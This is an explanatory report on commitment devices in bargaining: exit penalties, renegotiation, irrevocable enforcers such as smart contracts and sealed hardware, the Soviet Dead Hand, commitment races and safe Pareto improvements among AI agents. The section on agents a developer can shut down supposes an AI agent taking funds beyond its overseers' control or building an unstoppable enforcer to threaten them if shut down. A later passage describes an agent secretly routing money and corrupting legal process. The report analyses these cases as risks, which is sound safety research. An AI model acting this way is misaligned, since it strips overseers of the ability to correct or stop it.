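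Suppose a contractor needs a task done. If it signs nothing now, it will later find someone to do it for either 4 or 12, with equal probability, for an average of 8. A worker can earn 9 elsewhere. They cannot agree on a fully binding contract, because the contractor will pay at most 8 and the worker wants at least 9.

Now suppose they agree on a price of 10, and the contractor can leave by paying the worker 1. If the cheap alternative appears, the contractor leaves and pays 5 in total, and the worker gets 1 from the contractor and 9 from the other job. Otherwise, the contractor pays the worker 10. The contractor pays 7.5 on average instead of 8, and the worker gets 10 instead of 9.

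The main complication is that each side may wait for the other to leave first. Suppose the price is 10 and either side can leave by paying the other 1. The contractor finds someone who will do the task for 8, and the worker finds a job that pays 12. Each would gain 1 by leaving, but would gain 3 if the other left and paid the penalty. If they decide at the same time, and the penalties cancel when both leave, each does better by staying when it thinks the other is more likely than not to leave. Neither knows what the other has been offered, so both may stay in a contract they would be better off without. Sandholm and Lesser show that leveled commitment raises both sides' expected payoffs despite this behaviour.

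Agents could also negotiate the penalty. In experiments by An and Lesser, agents that bargained over the penalty and the price together achieved higher social welfare than agents whose penalties were set for them.

Exit penalties of this kind suit promises better than threats. In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose A has promised to cooperate if B does, and can break the promise by paying B 2.5. Defecting would leave A with 2.5 after the payment, compared with 3 for cooperating, so A keeps its promise. A could still break it if defecting unexpectedly became worth much more, and B would receive some compensation. But the penalty for dropping a threat would go to the target, who wants the threat dropped. In the ultimatum game, for example, A would waive any penalty that stopped B from accepting an offer of 1.

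### The clause that forbids change

B and its third party might add a clause to their contract that forbids any change to it. In *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*, Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz (2026) explain that courts generally refuse to enforce such clauses because they conflict with freedom of contract. Their main example is the New York case *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co* (1919).

An employer sent Beatty to the Yukon to investigate mining claims. His contract barred him from taking an interest in similar businesses and required any change to its terms to be in writing. He and a partner bought rights to other claims nearby. The employer's president and general manager consented to this, but not in writing. The employer later bought the claims and argued that its spoken consent didn't count.

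Judge Cardozo rejected this argument in *Beatty v Guggenheim Exploration Co*. "The clause which forbids a change, may be changed like any other," he wrote. In his view, two people who make a contract cannot give up their power to make another. He added that the employer would have lost anyway, because it had chosen not to claim Beatty's profits when it consented. Two judges dissented.

The principle allows the parties to change a contract by agreement, but does not allow one party to withdraw without the other's consent. A promise therefore still has some protection, because the person it benefits can refuse to release the promiser. A threat backed by a contract with a third party has much less, because both parties to that contract may want to cancel it.

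Attar and colleagues propose a way to deter renegotiation without asking courts to forbid it. They consider an employer who cannot observe how hard a worker tries, and therefore pays more for good results. Once the worker has made the effort, both sides would prefer to replace this uncertain pay with a fixed wage, because the worker dislikes risk. But a worker who expects a fixed wage has no reason to make the effort.

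Under one proposed contract, a worker who receives a new offer can privately report it to the mechanism that runs the contract. The mechanism then tosses a coin and shows only her the result. One result improves her terms under the old contract, so she keeps it. The other worsens them, so she accepts the employer's offer. This makes renegotiation so expensive that the employer never tries it. Her report and the coin toss stay private during the talks, but anyone can verify them if the original contract takes effect.

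Attar and colleagues demonstrated this with a smart contract, and argue that the idea extends to other kinds of renegotiation. But the idea relies on a worker who can choose whichever contract suits her better. It would not help B if B could order its own machine to stop.

Joint renegotiation can also weaken fines that players have adopted together. Suppose A defects against a cooperating B in the prisoner's dilemma, and an enforcer is about to destroy 2.5 of A's money. If the two can cancel the fine together, A can pay B 1.25 to agree. A ends up with 3.75, more than the 3 it would have got by cooperating. If players always split the savings equally, a fine has to exceed 4, instead of 2, to deter defection against a cooperator. As in the repeated game, a forfeit paid to B avoids this problem.

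### Managers who can override the algorithm

Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, several of whom work at the online retailer Zalando, note that managers can often adjust or override the prices their firms' algorithms choose. A rival therefore has to predict what the manager will do as well as the algorithm.

Theoretical models often leave out the manager. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, name Leisten's work on algorithmic competition with humans as one of the few exceptions. They tested the effect of human control in an experiment in which 300 people played a repeated pricing game in pairs. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper firm, at prices up to 4. The game had a 95% chance of continuing after each round.

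A third of the participants set their own prices. Another third could hand over pricing to an algorithm at the start of each game, but could not take back control until the game ended. The rest could opt to receive the algorithm's recommendations and could override them in any round. The algorithm had learned to charge 4 as long as both firms did, to charge 1 if the rival deviated, and to return to 4 after both had charged 1.

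Undercutting this algorithm lowers a firm's expected profit. A firm that charges 3 while the algorithm charges 4 earns 180 in that round, but only 30 in the next if both then charge 1. Allowing for the chance that the game ends, the firm can expect to earn 208.5 over the two rounds, compared with 234 if it charges 4 in both.

Many participants undercut the algorithm or overrode its recommendations. In the first of the five games, prices were highest in the group that could delegate completely. By the last game, prices were lower in both groups with access to the algorithm than in the group without it. Overrides cannot explain the whole decline, because prices also fell in the group where delegation was binding. Participants in that group could still choose not to use the algorithm and set low prices themselves.

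People were also more willing to use the algorithm when they could override it. Principals may therefore be less willing to adopt enforcers they cannot revoke, even though the ability to override an enforcer can make their commitments less credible.

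## Building an enforcer that its principal cannot recall

To make an enforcer irrevocable, B has to give up control of something, such as money, a running program or the legal right to act. Every available method leaves somebody who could still undo the arrangement, though sometimes only at great expense. How firmly B is bound depends on who that is and what would persuade them to undo it.

### What happens when the machine stops

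Whichever technology B uses, it matters whether B keeps its own power to accept offers. If B's machine only watches for low offers and sends rejections, B can unplug it after A offers 1 and accept the 1. But B could instead give up its power to accept and transfer it to a machine that accepts only offers of 3. B could still unplug this machine but would have no reason to, because nobody could then accept any offer and B would get 0.

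This works for threats to withhold something and for promises to pay money that has already left the principal's hands, but not for threats to do damage. The machine has to act to carry out those threats, so stopping it prevents the damage.

### Smart contracts

A smart contract locks the assets that B deposits in it. B can't change the rules for releasing them by tampering with its own computer, because many other computers run the same program and check it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) notes that an AI agent can already commit to a conditional payment this way, and that the recipient can verify the contract.

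Programmers often keep an upgrade key, which lets them replace a contract's code to fix bugs. Whoever holds the key can also use it to release B from its commitment. A waiting period before changes take effect can help. If the wait is a day and A has to make its offer and get a reply within an hour, B's threat holds for this bargain, and B can still correct the contract before the next one.

A contract can also act only on data that reaches the blockchain. Chan and colleagues give the example of an agreement about a building's appearance, which needs a reliable digital source of information about the building. Whoever supplies that information can cancel any penalty that depends on it. If a fine of 2.5 depends on a report that A defected, A would pay the supplier up to 2.5 for a false report.

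Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that the people who assemble the blocks can exploit agents' commitments the way miners exploit customers' trades. An agent might also flood the network so that its rivals' commitments never arrive. Both tactics can affect who commits first, which decides the outcome in the ultimatum game, but neither rewrites a contract already in place.

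The network as a whole can undo almost anything by agreeing to change its records. In 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund run by a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and drained about a third of its money. Most of the network adopted new software that returned the money to investors, but a minority kept the old records, and the blockchain split in two. Few bargains would be important enough to provoke this, so such contracts are most secure when the stakes are modest.

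Blockchains can run only fairly simple programs. If a commitment depends on something larger, such as a neural network, the other side needs to know that the promised program ran. Sun and colleagues describe two solutions. The operator can supply a cryptographic proof, which in 2023 was possible for networks about the size of GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) but took 10 to 20 times as long as running the network alone. Alternatively, others can monitor the operator and penalise cheating. Most deployed systems relied on penalties, which fail when the gain from cheating once exceeds the penalty. Sun and colleagues cite a $20 million loss from an exploit of this type.

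### Sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated area of a processor where even the computer's owner can't read or alter a running program or its data. It can also prove to outsiders which program is running. According to *Conditional Recall*, Nvidia's Hopper chips can run language models inside such an environment with a slowdown of no more than 7%, and developers have begun to deploy autonomous AI agents on this kind of hardware.

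The owner can still cut the power, but this matters only if stopping the machine would help the owner. The manufacturer is another weak point, because outsiders rely on it to certify that the chip is genuine. Attackers have also extracted secrets from sealed programs by studying their timing and memory use.

Sealed hardware can hold any program, including one that a blockchain could not run. It can also support a commitment to forget. *Conditional Recall* gives the example of a shopkeeper who sells to the same customer on two days. The customer values the product at between 0 and 1, and the shopkeeper considers every value equally likely. If she remembers the first day, she charges 0.3 at first, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 otherwise. Customers who value the product at less than 0.6 don't buy on the first day, to avoid the higher price on the second. Her total earnings average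 0.45. If she could prove that she would forget, she would charge 0.5 each day, and her total earnings would average 0.5.

Forgetting can also protect against extortion. In another of the paper's examples, a mafia kills business owners who offer it too little, to frighten others into paying more. If all the owners provably forgot the past, killing would no longer build a reputation, and a mafia that cared only about money would accept small payments. If only one owner forgot, that owner would gain nothing, because the mafia would still want to frighten the rest. Forgetting also would not help against a machine already set to punish low offers.

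### Split keys

B can also divide control of its enforcer among several people, so that, say, three of five keyholders must agree to stop it. Whether this strengthens the threat depends on how easily each keyholder gives in. In the ultimatum game, A makes the low offer if B has more than a one-third chance of stopping the enforcer.

| Chance that each keyholder agrees to stop the machine | One keyholder | Three of five | Four of five |
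|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 9% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 34% |

Requiring three of five keyholders to agree is just enough to make the threat work if each agrees 40% of the time. If each agrees 60% of the time, B is more likely to stop the machine under this rule than with only one keyholder.

These figures optimistically assume that the keyholders decide independently. B can truthfully tell all five that stopping the machine would earn B one unit and cost them nothing. They would be harder to persuade if they had their own money at stake. If each would forfeit 0.4 by agreeing, three of them would want at least 1.2 in compensation, which is more than B would gain.

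### Arbitrators and courts

Leskelä's jointly built arbitrator would also spread control among several parties. If agents of similar ability build it together, none of them can easily bias it in secret. It could judge the sincerity of almost any commitment, but it would have to keep growing to stay ahead of the agents it judged. It would depend on the agents for resources, so they could disable it by jointly withdrawing support. She suggests they might need it only until they had made most of the valuable commitments.

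Courts can handle complicated agreements because a judge can interpret terms that the parties left vague. But a legal duty is relatively easy to undo. The parties can usually change it by agreement, as the *Beatty* case showed. A judge can also decline to enforce it, and a legislature can change the law. Courts also won't enforce a threat to commit a crime. For an AI agent, someone must first connect it to a person or company that can answer for it, a step Chan and colleagues call identity binding.

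Courts can override some technical devices by ordering a keyholder to use a key, but this fails if there is no key. In 2024 a United States appeals court considered sanctions against Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency payments. It ruled that some of the service's smart contracts were not property the Treasury could block, because nobody could own or control them.

| Method | What it locks | Who could still undo it | What it can express |
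|---|---|---|---|
| Smart contract | deposited assets | holder of an upgrade key, data supplier, most of the network together | payments that depend on digital records |
| Sealed hardware | a program and its data | owner (by cutting the power), manufacturer, skilled attacker | anything a program can do, including forgetting |
| Split keys | the power to stop or change an enforcer | enough keyholders together | whatever the enforcer can |
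| Joint arbitrator | a judgement of sincerity | its builders together | almost any commitment, if it works |
| Court | a legal duty | the parties together, judges, legislators | complicated but lawful agreements |

### When the trigger is wrong

An enforcer that nobody can stop will also act on its mistakes. Players may be able to tolerate an occasional wrongful fine, but some errors are too harmful to risk. If an automatic retaliation system has a 1% chance each year of acting on a false alarm, it has about a 26% chance of doing so at least once in 30 years.

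The larger a threat is, the less it needs to be irrevocable. If the threatened loss is ten times the demand, the target does better to give in even if the principal would stop the enforcer four times out of five. Removing the off switch would then gain the principal nothing and would take away its chance to correct an error. It would help only if the target were almost certain that the principal would relent.

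### The Soviet dead hand

The designers of the Soviet Union's system for automatic nuclear retaliation, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, worried less that Soviet leaders would relent after an attack than that the attack would kill them all. Blair (2014) writes that American presidents gave some generals and admirals conditional authority to launch nuclear weapons, but that the Soviet leadership, used to central control, refused to do the same.

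Much of the evidence comes from interviews with former Soviet officials for a study that a Pentagon contractor completed in 1995. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published the study and summarised its conflicting testimony in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. One official had calculated that the country could launch only 2% of its missiles after a full-scale attack. To raise that share, Soviet engineers developed command missiles, which would take off from hardened silos and transmit launch orders to the surviving weapons. The study concluded that the command missiles were very probably in service by the mid-to-late 1970s.

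The witnesses disagreed about whether a machine could launch the command missiles. Vitalii Kataev and General Varfolomei Korobushin said that it could, once the leadership had activated the system in a crisis. Kataev said sensors would then respond to the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density caused by nuclear explosions. Viktor Surikov said he had helped design this trigger, but that Marshal Akhromeev had rejected it on Korobushin's own advice. General Andrian Danilevich said the Soviets had stopped developing such systems because they found them too dangerous and unreliable.

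The study concluded that the automatic trigger had probably reached the design stage and might have reached testing, but could not establish that it was ever fully in use. Blair, by contrast, states that the Soviets did build an apparatus that automated retaliation. The study also acknowledges that memories may have faded.

Nicholas Thompson gave another account in *Wired* in 2009. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost if You Keep it a Secret!* (2009), his sources said that if an attack destroyed the chain of command, the system would give launch authority to one man in a hidden bunker. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* reports that in Thompson's version the system began operating in 1985, several years later than Kataev remembered.

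Every witness who said the system existed described some human control over it. In Kataev's account, the leadership had to activate it, and in Thompson's, a man in a bunker had to press the button. Even a government desperate to guarantee retaliation seems to have been reluctant to leave the whole decision to a machine.

The system could deter the United States only if Americans knew about it, but the Soviet military did not even tell Yuli Kvitsinsky, the country's lead arms negotiator. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when Thompson described the system to James Woolsey, a former CIA director, Woolsey said he hoped the Soviets had been "more sensible than that". An American planner who thought killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation had as much reason to try it as before the system was built. The Soviets therefore accepted the risk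 of an accident without getting the deterrence that might have justified it.

Two of Thompson's sources, Valery Yarynich and a man named Zheleznyakov, said the system was meant to restrain the Soviet Union's own leaders, in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who was sure that retaliation would follow an attack even if he died had less reason to launch missiles on an uncertain warning. If this was the aim, the system would not have required publicity, because it needed to convince only people in Moscow.

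Imbrie and Buchanan's *Hitting the Books* describes how alarms in a Moscow bunker signalled an American attack in the autumn of 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty, correctly judged that they were false. A machine set to retaliate after such an alarm would have started a nuclear war. The trigger that Kataev described might not have, because it responded to explosions instead of warnings.

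Launching on warning offers no such protection. The United States made it part of its nuclear strategy in the late 1970s, and the Soviet Union followed. Declassified records posted by the National Security Archive (2019) show that critics often objected to the risk of accidental launches. Leskelä mentions near-launches caused by unusual weather and notes that choosing a workable trigger for even a simple commitment device requires a good understanding of the device's surroundings.

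### Agents that a developer can shut down

AI developers deliberately keep the power to shut down, retrain or replace their agents. However sincere an agent is, its promises about its own behaviour hold only as long as the developer allows, so the agent can be no more credible than its developer. Users may have similar power. Chan and colleagues point out that a user can shut down an agent whose weights have been changed to commit it to a certain action.

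This limit doesn't apply to anything the agent has already put beyond the control of its user and developer. An agent with access to money could deposit it in a smart contract that neither of them can change, which would bind them as well as the agent. An agent can be more credible than its developer only by taking something out of the developer's control, so its power to commit conflicts with human oversight.

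Mistakes are one reason for developers to keep control. An agent might misunderstand its user and commit money to a project the user doesn't support, as Chan and colleagues warn, or an attacker might trick it into emptying the user's bank account. Chan and colleagues propose oversight layers, which let people reject an agent's actions, and rollbacks, which undo them. But if B's agent can roll back a commitment, A has no reason to rely on that commitment.

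A more serious danger is that an agent able to build an unstoppable enforcer could use it against its overseers, for example by setting it to cause damage if anyone shut the agent down. The developer would then be in A's position in the ultimatum game, facing a threat already in place.

A developer that keeps control of its agent may also lose little credibility. It is usually a company with assets and a reputation, and courts can hold it to a contract. If the developer signs the agreement, the other side has less need for an agent that can bind itself.

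People could also review commitments before they take effect and leave the enforcer alone afterwards. This would catch some mistakes without weakening the commitment. But Chan and colleagues warn that people may ignore requests for review if they are too frequent or complicated, and bargaining agents could produce a lot of requests.

### Capped deposits

The case for narrow exceptions is that a small, fixed deposit limits the possible loss. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a forfeit just above 2 secures cooperation if the enforcer makes no mistakes. If an agent can lock up at most 2.5, its principal can lose no more than that to a bug or a false report. The developer can still shut the agent down, because the deposit does not depend on the agent continuing to run.

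A cap alone wouldn't prevent agents from using deposits to back threats. One remedy is to require that every forfeited deposit go to the other player, who may waive it. As with exit penalties, the target of a threat would waive the forfeit, so deposits would support promises but not threats.

The cap would have to apply to each principal's total instead of to each agent, or someone could run a thousand copies of an agent and post a thousand deposits. Sun and colleagues consider software agents more vulnerable than people to schemes that use many fake identities. Identity binding would make the cap easier to enforce. An expiry date would limit how long a mistake could tie up the money.

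A small deposit cannot secure an agreement if one side could gain far more by cheating than it would forfeit. This would probably be true of an agreement between leading AI companies to limit dangerous development.

### Agents that obey the law

Companies usually rely on courts to enforce large agreements, but AI agents willing to break the law could weaken this protection. Chan and colleagues mention that agents could be trained to follow the law, citing work by Cullen O'Keefe and others. O'Keefe has argued that such training would make it easier to agree, before artificial general intelligence arrives, on what will happen afterwards.

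In his example, companies X and Y are both close to building such a system. They consider an agreement to adopt minimum safety measures and share the profits, so that neither needs to race. But X worries that Y will build an agent to maximise the value of Y's shares. This agent might secretly earn money through a second agent and send it to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would have trouble recovering its share even if it discovered the scheme. The agent might also corrupt the legal process. X therefore has good reason not to sign, even if Y's current managers are sincere.

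O'Keefe proposes that both companies agree to use only law-following agents for advanced work and instruct those agents to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral third party, sworn to confidentiality, could inspect the agents and their development. In a dispute, neither company could use AI to its advantage unless the other had free and equal access to the same technology. Any ambiguity would be resolved in favour of tighter restrictions. He acknowledges that the arrangement would probably have gaps.

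The inspector would find it as hard as anyone else to predict an AI system's behaviour from its training. Y could also retrain its agent after the inspection, so X would need some assurance about later changes. But law-following agents would reduce the conflict between commitment and oversight, because Y could still shut its agent down while being unable to use it to evade the agreement. They would also refuse to carry out extortion where it is illegal. The proposal would be weaker between governments, because often no court can compel them to keep an agreement.

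## Incompatible commitments and ways to limit the damage

Suppose A and B are dividing something worth 1, and each can try to lock in a demand of 0.8 before they talk. If neither tries, they split it equally. Each attempt succeeds half the time, independently of the other. If only one side is locked in, the other concedes and gets 0.2. If both are locked in, there is no deal and both get nothing.

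| | B tries | B doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| A tries | 0.375, 0.375 | 0.65, 0.35 |
| A doesn't try | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If both sides try to commit, A is equally likely to get 0.8, 0.2, 0.5 or nothing, which averages 0.375. Each side does better by trying to commit, regardless of what the other does, so both try. Each then expects 0.375 instead of the 0.5 it would get if neither tried, and a quarter of negotiations collapse. The commitment devices therefore create a prisoner's dilemma.

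More reliable devices turn this into a game of Chicken. If attempts succeed 90% of the time, a side that tries to commit alone expects a payoff of 0.77. If its opponent tries, it expects 0.095 from trying too and 0.23 from holding back. Each side therefore wants to try only if the other doesn't. If they misjudge each other and both try, 81% of negotiations collapse.

### When demands collide

Vincent Crawford published the first formal model of this problem in 1982. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), each bargainer in Crawford's model announces a demand and then privately learns the cost of backing down, which is either zero or more than the total being divided. If a high cost is unlikely, every equilibrium involves some risk of disagreement.

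In a 2008 model by Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen, a device forces each player, with fixed probabilities, either to stick to its demand or to back down. Dutta reports that both players then demand the entire pie. In the example above, A's demand affects A's payoff only when A is locked in and B isn't, and raising it doesn't make B less likely to be free to concede. A might therefore as well demand 1 instead of 0.8, and so might B.

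The result is very different if players can choose to back down at a cost they both know. In Muthoo (1996), *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, each player claims a share and can later revoke that claim at a cost. Under certain assumptions there is a single Nash equilibrium, in which a player gets a larger share the more steeply its own cost of revoking rises. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) summarises the theory for such cases as predicting that the outcome is efficient and that commitment typically affects only each player's share.

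Dutta studies a case in between, where the players don't know the cost of backing down when they make their demands but learn it almost exactly before deciding whether to concede. Suppose A demands 0.8, B demands 0.7, and backing down costs either of them 0.25. B would get 0.2 by conceding, less than the cost, so B sticks to its demand. A would get 0.3, more than the cost, so A concedes and B gets 0.7. At lower costs either player could gain by conceding, but Dutta shows that the player with the higher demand still backs down if the gap between the demands is large enough. Each player therefore wants its demand to be the smaller of the two, and no pair of incompatible demands is stable. If the players' costs are independent, disagreement is ruled out only when high costs are likely enough.

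An enforcer that nobody can recall is closer to the commitment devices of Crawford or of Ellingsen and Miettinen than to Muthoo's. If both sides have one and their demands are incompatible, neither can back down to save the deal. A machine that its principal can stop by accepting a known, moderate penalty would give the principal less leverage but reduce the risk of deadlock.

With more than two parties, the voting rule also matters. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* finds that there is always an inefficient equilibrium when agreement must be unanimous, but that every equilibrium is efficient under any majority or supermajority rule. A likely reason is that a majority can leave out a player who has locked in too high a demand.

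### Racing to commit

If a player can make the other give way by committing first, both have reason to commit quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo called this a "commitment race" in 2019. The danger is that agents bind themselves before they have thought about what to demand or found out what others are doing, and then cannot undo the mistake.

Even careful agents can make incompatible commitments. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in 60% before either finds out. If each commits at a random moment in the same ten days and verification takes two days, there is a 36% chance that both commit without knowing about the other's commitment. Cutting the delay to an hour reduces this to under 1%. But if both are rushing to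 be first, their commitments will be closer together than random timing suggests, so the risk will be higher.

DiGiovanni points out that making the demands conditional may not solve the problem, because an AI that is known to back down invites others to demand more. Suppose each AI demands 60% unless it learns that the other has made an incompatible commitment, and two such demands lead to an equal split. Either AI could then get 60% instead of 50% by making its own demand unconditional, so they again face a game of Chicken.

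Programs that read each other's code can also make incompatible commitments. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe two AI assistants scheduling a meeting. If they agree on slot 1, the first principal gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, slot 3 gives each principal 1, and both get nothing if the assistants don't agree. Suppose each side expects the other's program to insist on its own favourite slot unless it meets a program that never gives way. The best reply is then a program that never gives way, so both sides submit one and the meeting doesn't happen.

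Incompatible commitments can arise when each player responds sensibly to a mistaken belief about the other's program. Program equilibrium avoids this outcome by assuming that each player predicts the other's program correctly. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible, and so more attractive, but may also let agents verify cooperative ones.

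### Committing a little at a time

*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, June 2026) describes two agents, Alice and Bob, who can each choose a complete program gradually. Bargaining has two phases. The first ends when each agent knows which single program the other has committed to. In the second, they exchange demands and say what they will do if talks fail. Either their demands are compatible and they divide the resource, or they lock in incompatible demands and carry out their fallback plans.

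Before the first phase ends, an agent has three kinds of action available at any moment:

1. It can commit to some limits on its eventual program and try to communicate them, possibly with a delay.
2. It can open or close a channel through which it learns about the other's commitments.
3. It can prepare, for example by thinking longer or developing better ways to commit.

A partial commitment lets an agent protect itself early without deciding everything at once. Alice might bind herself never to accept less than half, or hand her remaining decisions to a successor trained to follow certain principles, and settle the details once she knows more.

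An agent can defend itself against being rushed by closing the channel through which it would learn of the other side's commitment. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program that she cannot yet prove she will follow. Bob might commit to a high demand in the meantime, but only if he expects it to influence her. If she shows him that she will not see his commitment until she has made her own, he has less reason to make it. DiGiovanni warns that this is risky because Bob may do the same, and then both would commit without seeing the other's commitment, as in the opening example. Closing the channel also does nothing about a demand Bob has already locked in.

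The model describes the choices agents face but does not yet predict what they will do. It assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that the agents have no private information, but not that they reach a Nash equilibrium. It also leaves out the agents' developers, who might decide in advance which commitments an agent may make.

### Refusing to give in

An agent might also protect itself by adopting a policy of never yielding to threats. Suppose an extorter demands 1 and threatens to destroy something worth 10 to the target, at a loss of 0.5 to itself. If the extorter knows that the target never yields, it has nothing to gain from making the threat and so no reason to make it.

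The main objection is that the extorter may have committed before it knew about the policy. Its machine will then carry out the threat, and the target will lose 10 to avoid paying 1.

Extorters may deliberately commit early, without checking whom they are dealing with. An extorter that threatens everybody and always follows through gains 1 from each target that pays and loses 0.5 on each that refuses, so it profits if more than a third of targets pay. Refusal therefore deters extortion best when it is common, but a target already facing an irrevocable threat would do better to pay and let others refuse.

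It can also be hard to say what counts as a threat. If A thinks an equal split is fair and B thinks it deserves 0.6, each may see the other's position as extortion. If neither ever yields, they never reach a deal. A could instead accept 0.4 slightly less than five times in six. Demanding 0.6 would then give B slightly less on average than the 0.5 it would get from an equal split, so B would gain nothing by the demand. If B insisted anyway, talks would fail about one time in six instead of every time.

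### Making the clash less costly

All these replies are meant to prevent incompatible demands. A *safe Pareto improvement* instead reduces the harm if demands do clash. It is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies were.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, introduce the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission of experts. A country can demand the desert or refrain, and can do either with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both commissions will choose to arm. With illustrative payoffs, this leaves the following game:

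| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The parliaments don't know how likely this is, because they don't know how their commissions will decide. Each might therefore expect its own commission to win the desert, so they would struggle to agree on a fixed compromise.

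Instead, the two parliaments can each order their commission not to raise an army and to treat conflicting unarmed demands as being as bad as war. Each order takes effect only if the other parliament gives the same one. The commissions still face a game with the same payoffs, so they should make the same demands as before. But if both demand the desert, they have no armies to fight with, so the countries might get 1 each even though the commissions score the result as −5 each.

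The argument depends on only two assumptions about the commissions: they ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the moves and the scale of the payoffs. Neither parliament has to estimate the chance of war or decide what would be fair. But finding such an improvement can be difficult in large games. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete in their main setting.

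### Surrogate goals and simulated wars

A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. The principal gives its delegate an extra goal so that extorters will threaten that goal instead of something the principal values. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017, and Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

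Suppose a company's AI agent protects customer records worth 10. An extorter demands 2 and threatens to destroy the records, which would cost the extorter 1. If the agent gives in 80% of the time, the company loses 3.6 on average and the extorter gains 1.4.

A surrogate goal reduces the damage from extortion without reducing extortion itself. In this version of the example, the company makes its agent care just as much about keeping a certain meaningless file, which the extorter can delete at a cost of 0.9. If the agent gives in as often as before, the extorter gains 1.42 by threatening the file, slightly more than it gained from the original threat. The company's average loss falls to 1.6 because it no longer loses anything when the extorter carries out the threat.

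The agent must take threats to the file as seriously as threats to the records. If it gave in to threats to the file only half the time, the extorter would gain 0.55 by making them and would go back to threatening the records. The extorter must also believe that the agent cares about the file. DiGiovanni suggests that the target can make up for any remaining doubt by responding to surrogate threats that are noticeably easier to carry out.

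Simulated conflict works similarly for two-sided disputes. Suppose two AI systems each demand 60% of a resource worth 1 and go to war over it. Each has an even chance of winning, but the war destroys 60% of the resource, so each expects 0.2. They could agree beforehand to bargain exactly as they would have without the agreement, then simulate the war if talks fail and give the whole resource to the simulated winner, so each would expect 0.5. DiGiovanni mentions single combat between champions as a possible historical precedent, though with important differences.

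The agreement doesn't have to remove the conflict entirely. In another of DiGiovanni's examples, two agents negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands half the say, and the other demands 80%, with a doomsday device set to go off if it gets less. They might agree only that if talks fail, both will attempt a takeover without using the device.

### Would each side take part?

Sometimes no agent wants to join an agreement that would benefit everyone once they had all joined. An agent might worry that others will bargain harder if they see that it is willing to soften a conflict. The two sides might also insist on different improvements.

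DiGiovanni and colleagues show when agents would choose to take part, using programs that *renegotiate*. Each program has a default plan, and when two such programs meet, they compute the outcome of their defaults. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they play that instead. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In the scheduling game, two programs with defaults that demand different slots could both name slot 3, and each side would get 1 instead of nothing.

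The crucial assumption is that nobody punishes a program for being willing to renegotiate. Each player must be certain that if renegotiation fails, the other program will act as it would have if the player's own program had contained only the default. A player then never loses by adding a renegotiation step, and gains whenever the two programs propose the same improvement. This holds even if the players have mistaken beliefs about each other.

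The programs may still name different improvements. The first player might name slot 1 and the second slot 2, leaving them no better off than before. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve it by letting each program submit a set of acceptable outcomes, which may depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

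The first player can safely list outcomes that give the second player no more than 1, because the second could have got 1 anyway by conceding slot 1, so the offer doesn't reward it for being stubborn. If both players reason this way, each gets at least 1. In general, this method guarantees each player the lowest payoff it would get in any efficient outcome, which is roughly what it would get by conceding completely. The paper also proves that the method cannot guarantee more.

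The value of this guarantee depends on how bad conflict is. When two players are dividing a pie, a player who concedes completely gets 0. If failed talks also give both players 0, the guarantee adds nothing. It becomes valuable when fighting is worse than surrender, as in the desert example.

The result also requires the players to choose their programs independently and to verify how each program would have responded to alternatives. DiGiovanni reports that the first condition may be unnecessary but says this needs checking. He also identifies a flaw in the 2024 algorithm, which offers the fallback to any program that renegotiates, however aggressively, so an opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. Making the offer conditional seems to fix this, but he had not confirmed it formally.

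### Moral hazard

People who expect an agreement to soften conflict may take more risks. In the opening example with locks that work 90% of the time, if only A tries to commit, A's expected payoff is 0.77 and B's is 0.23. Trying as well would lower B's expected payoff to 0.095, so B doesn't try and no talks collapse.

Now suppose both sides have agreed that if they lock in clashing demands, each will get 0.2 instead of nothing. B now does no worse in a clash than by conceding, so it loses nothing by trying to commit. Both try, 81% of negotiations end in a clash, and each side expects about 0.26. B gains slightly and A loses heavily. The agreement makes each clash less damaging, but clashes become so much more common that the combined payoff falls from 1 to 0.51.

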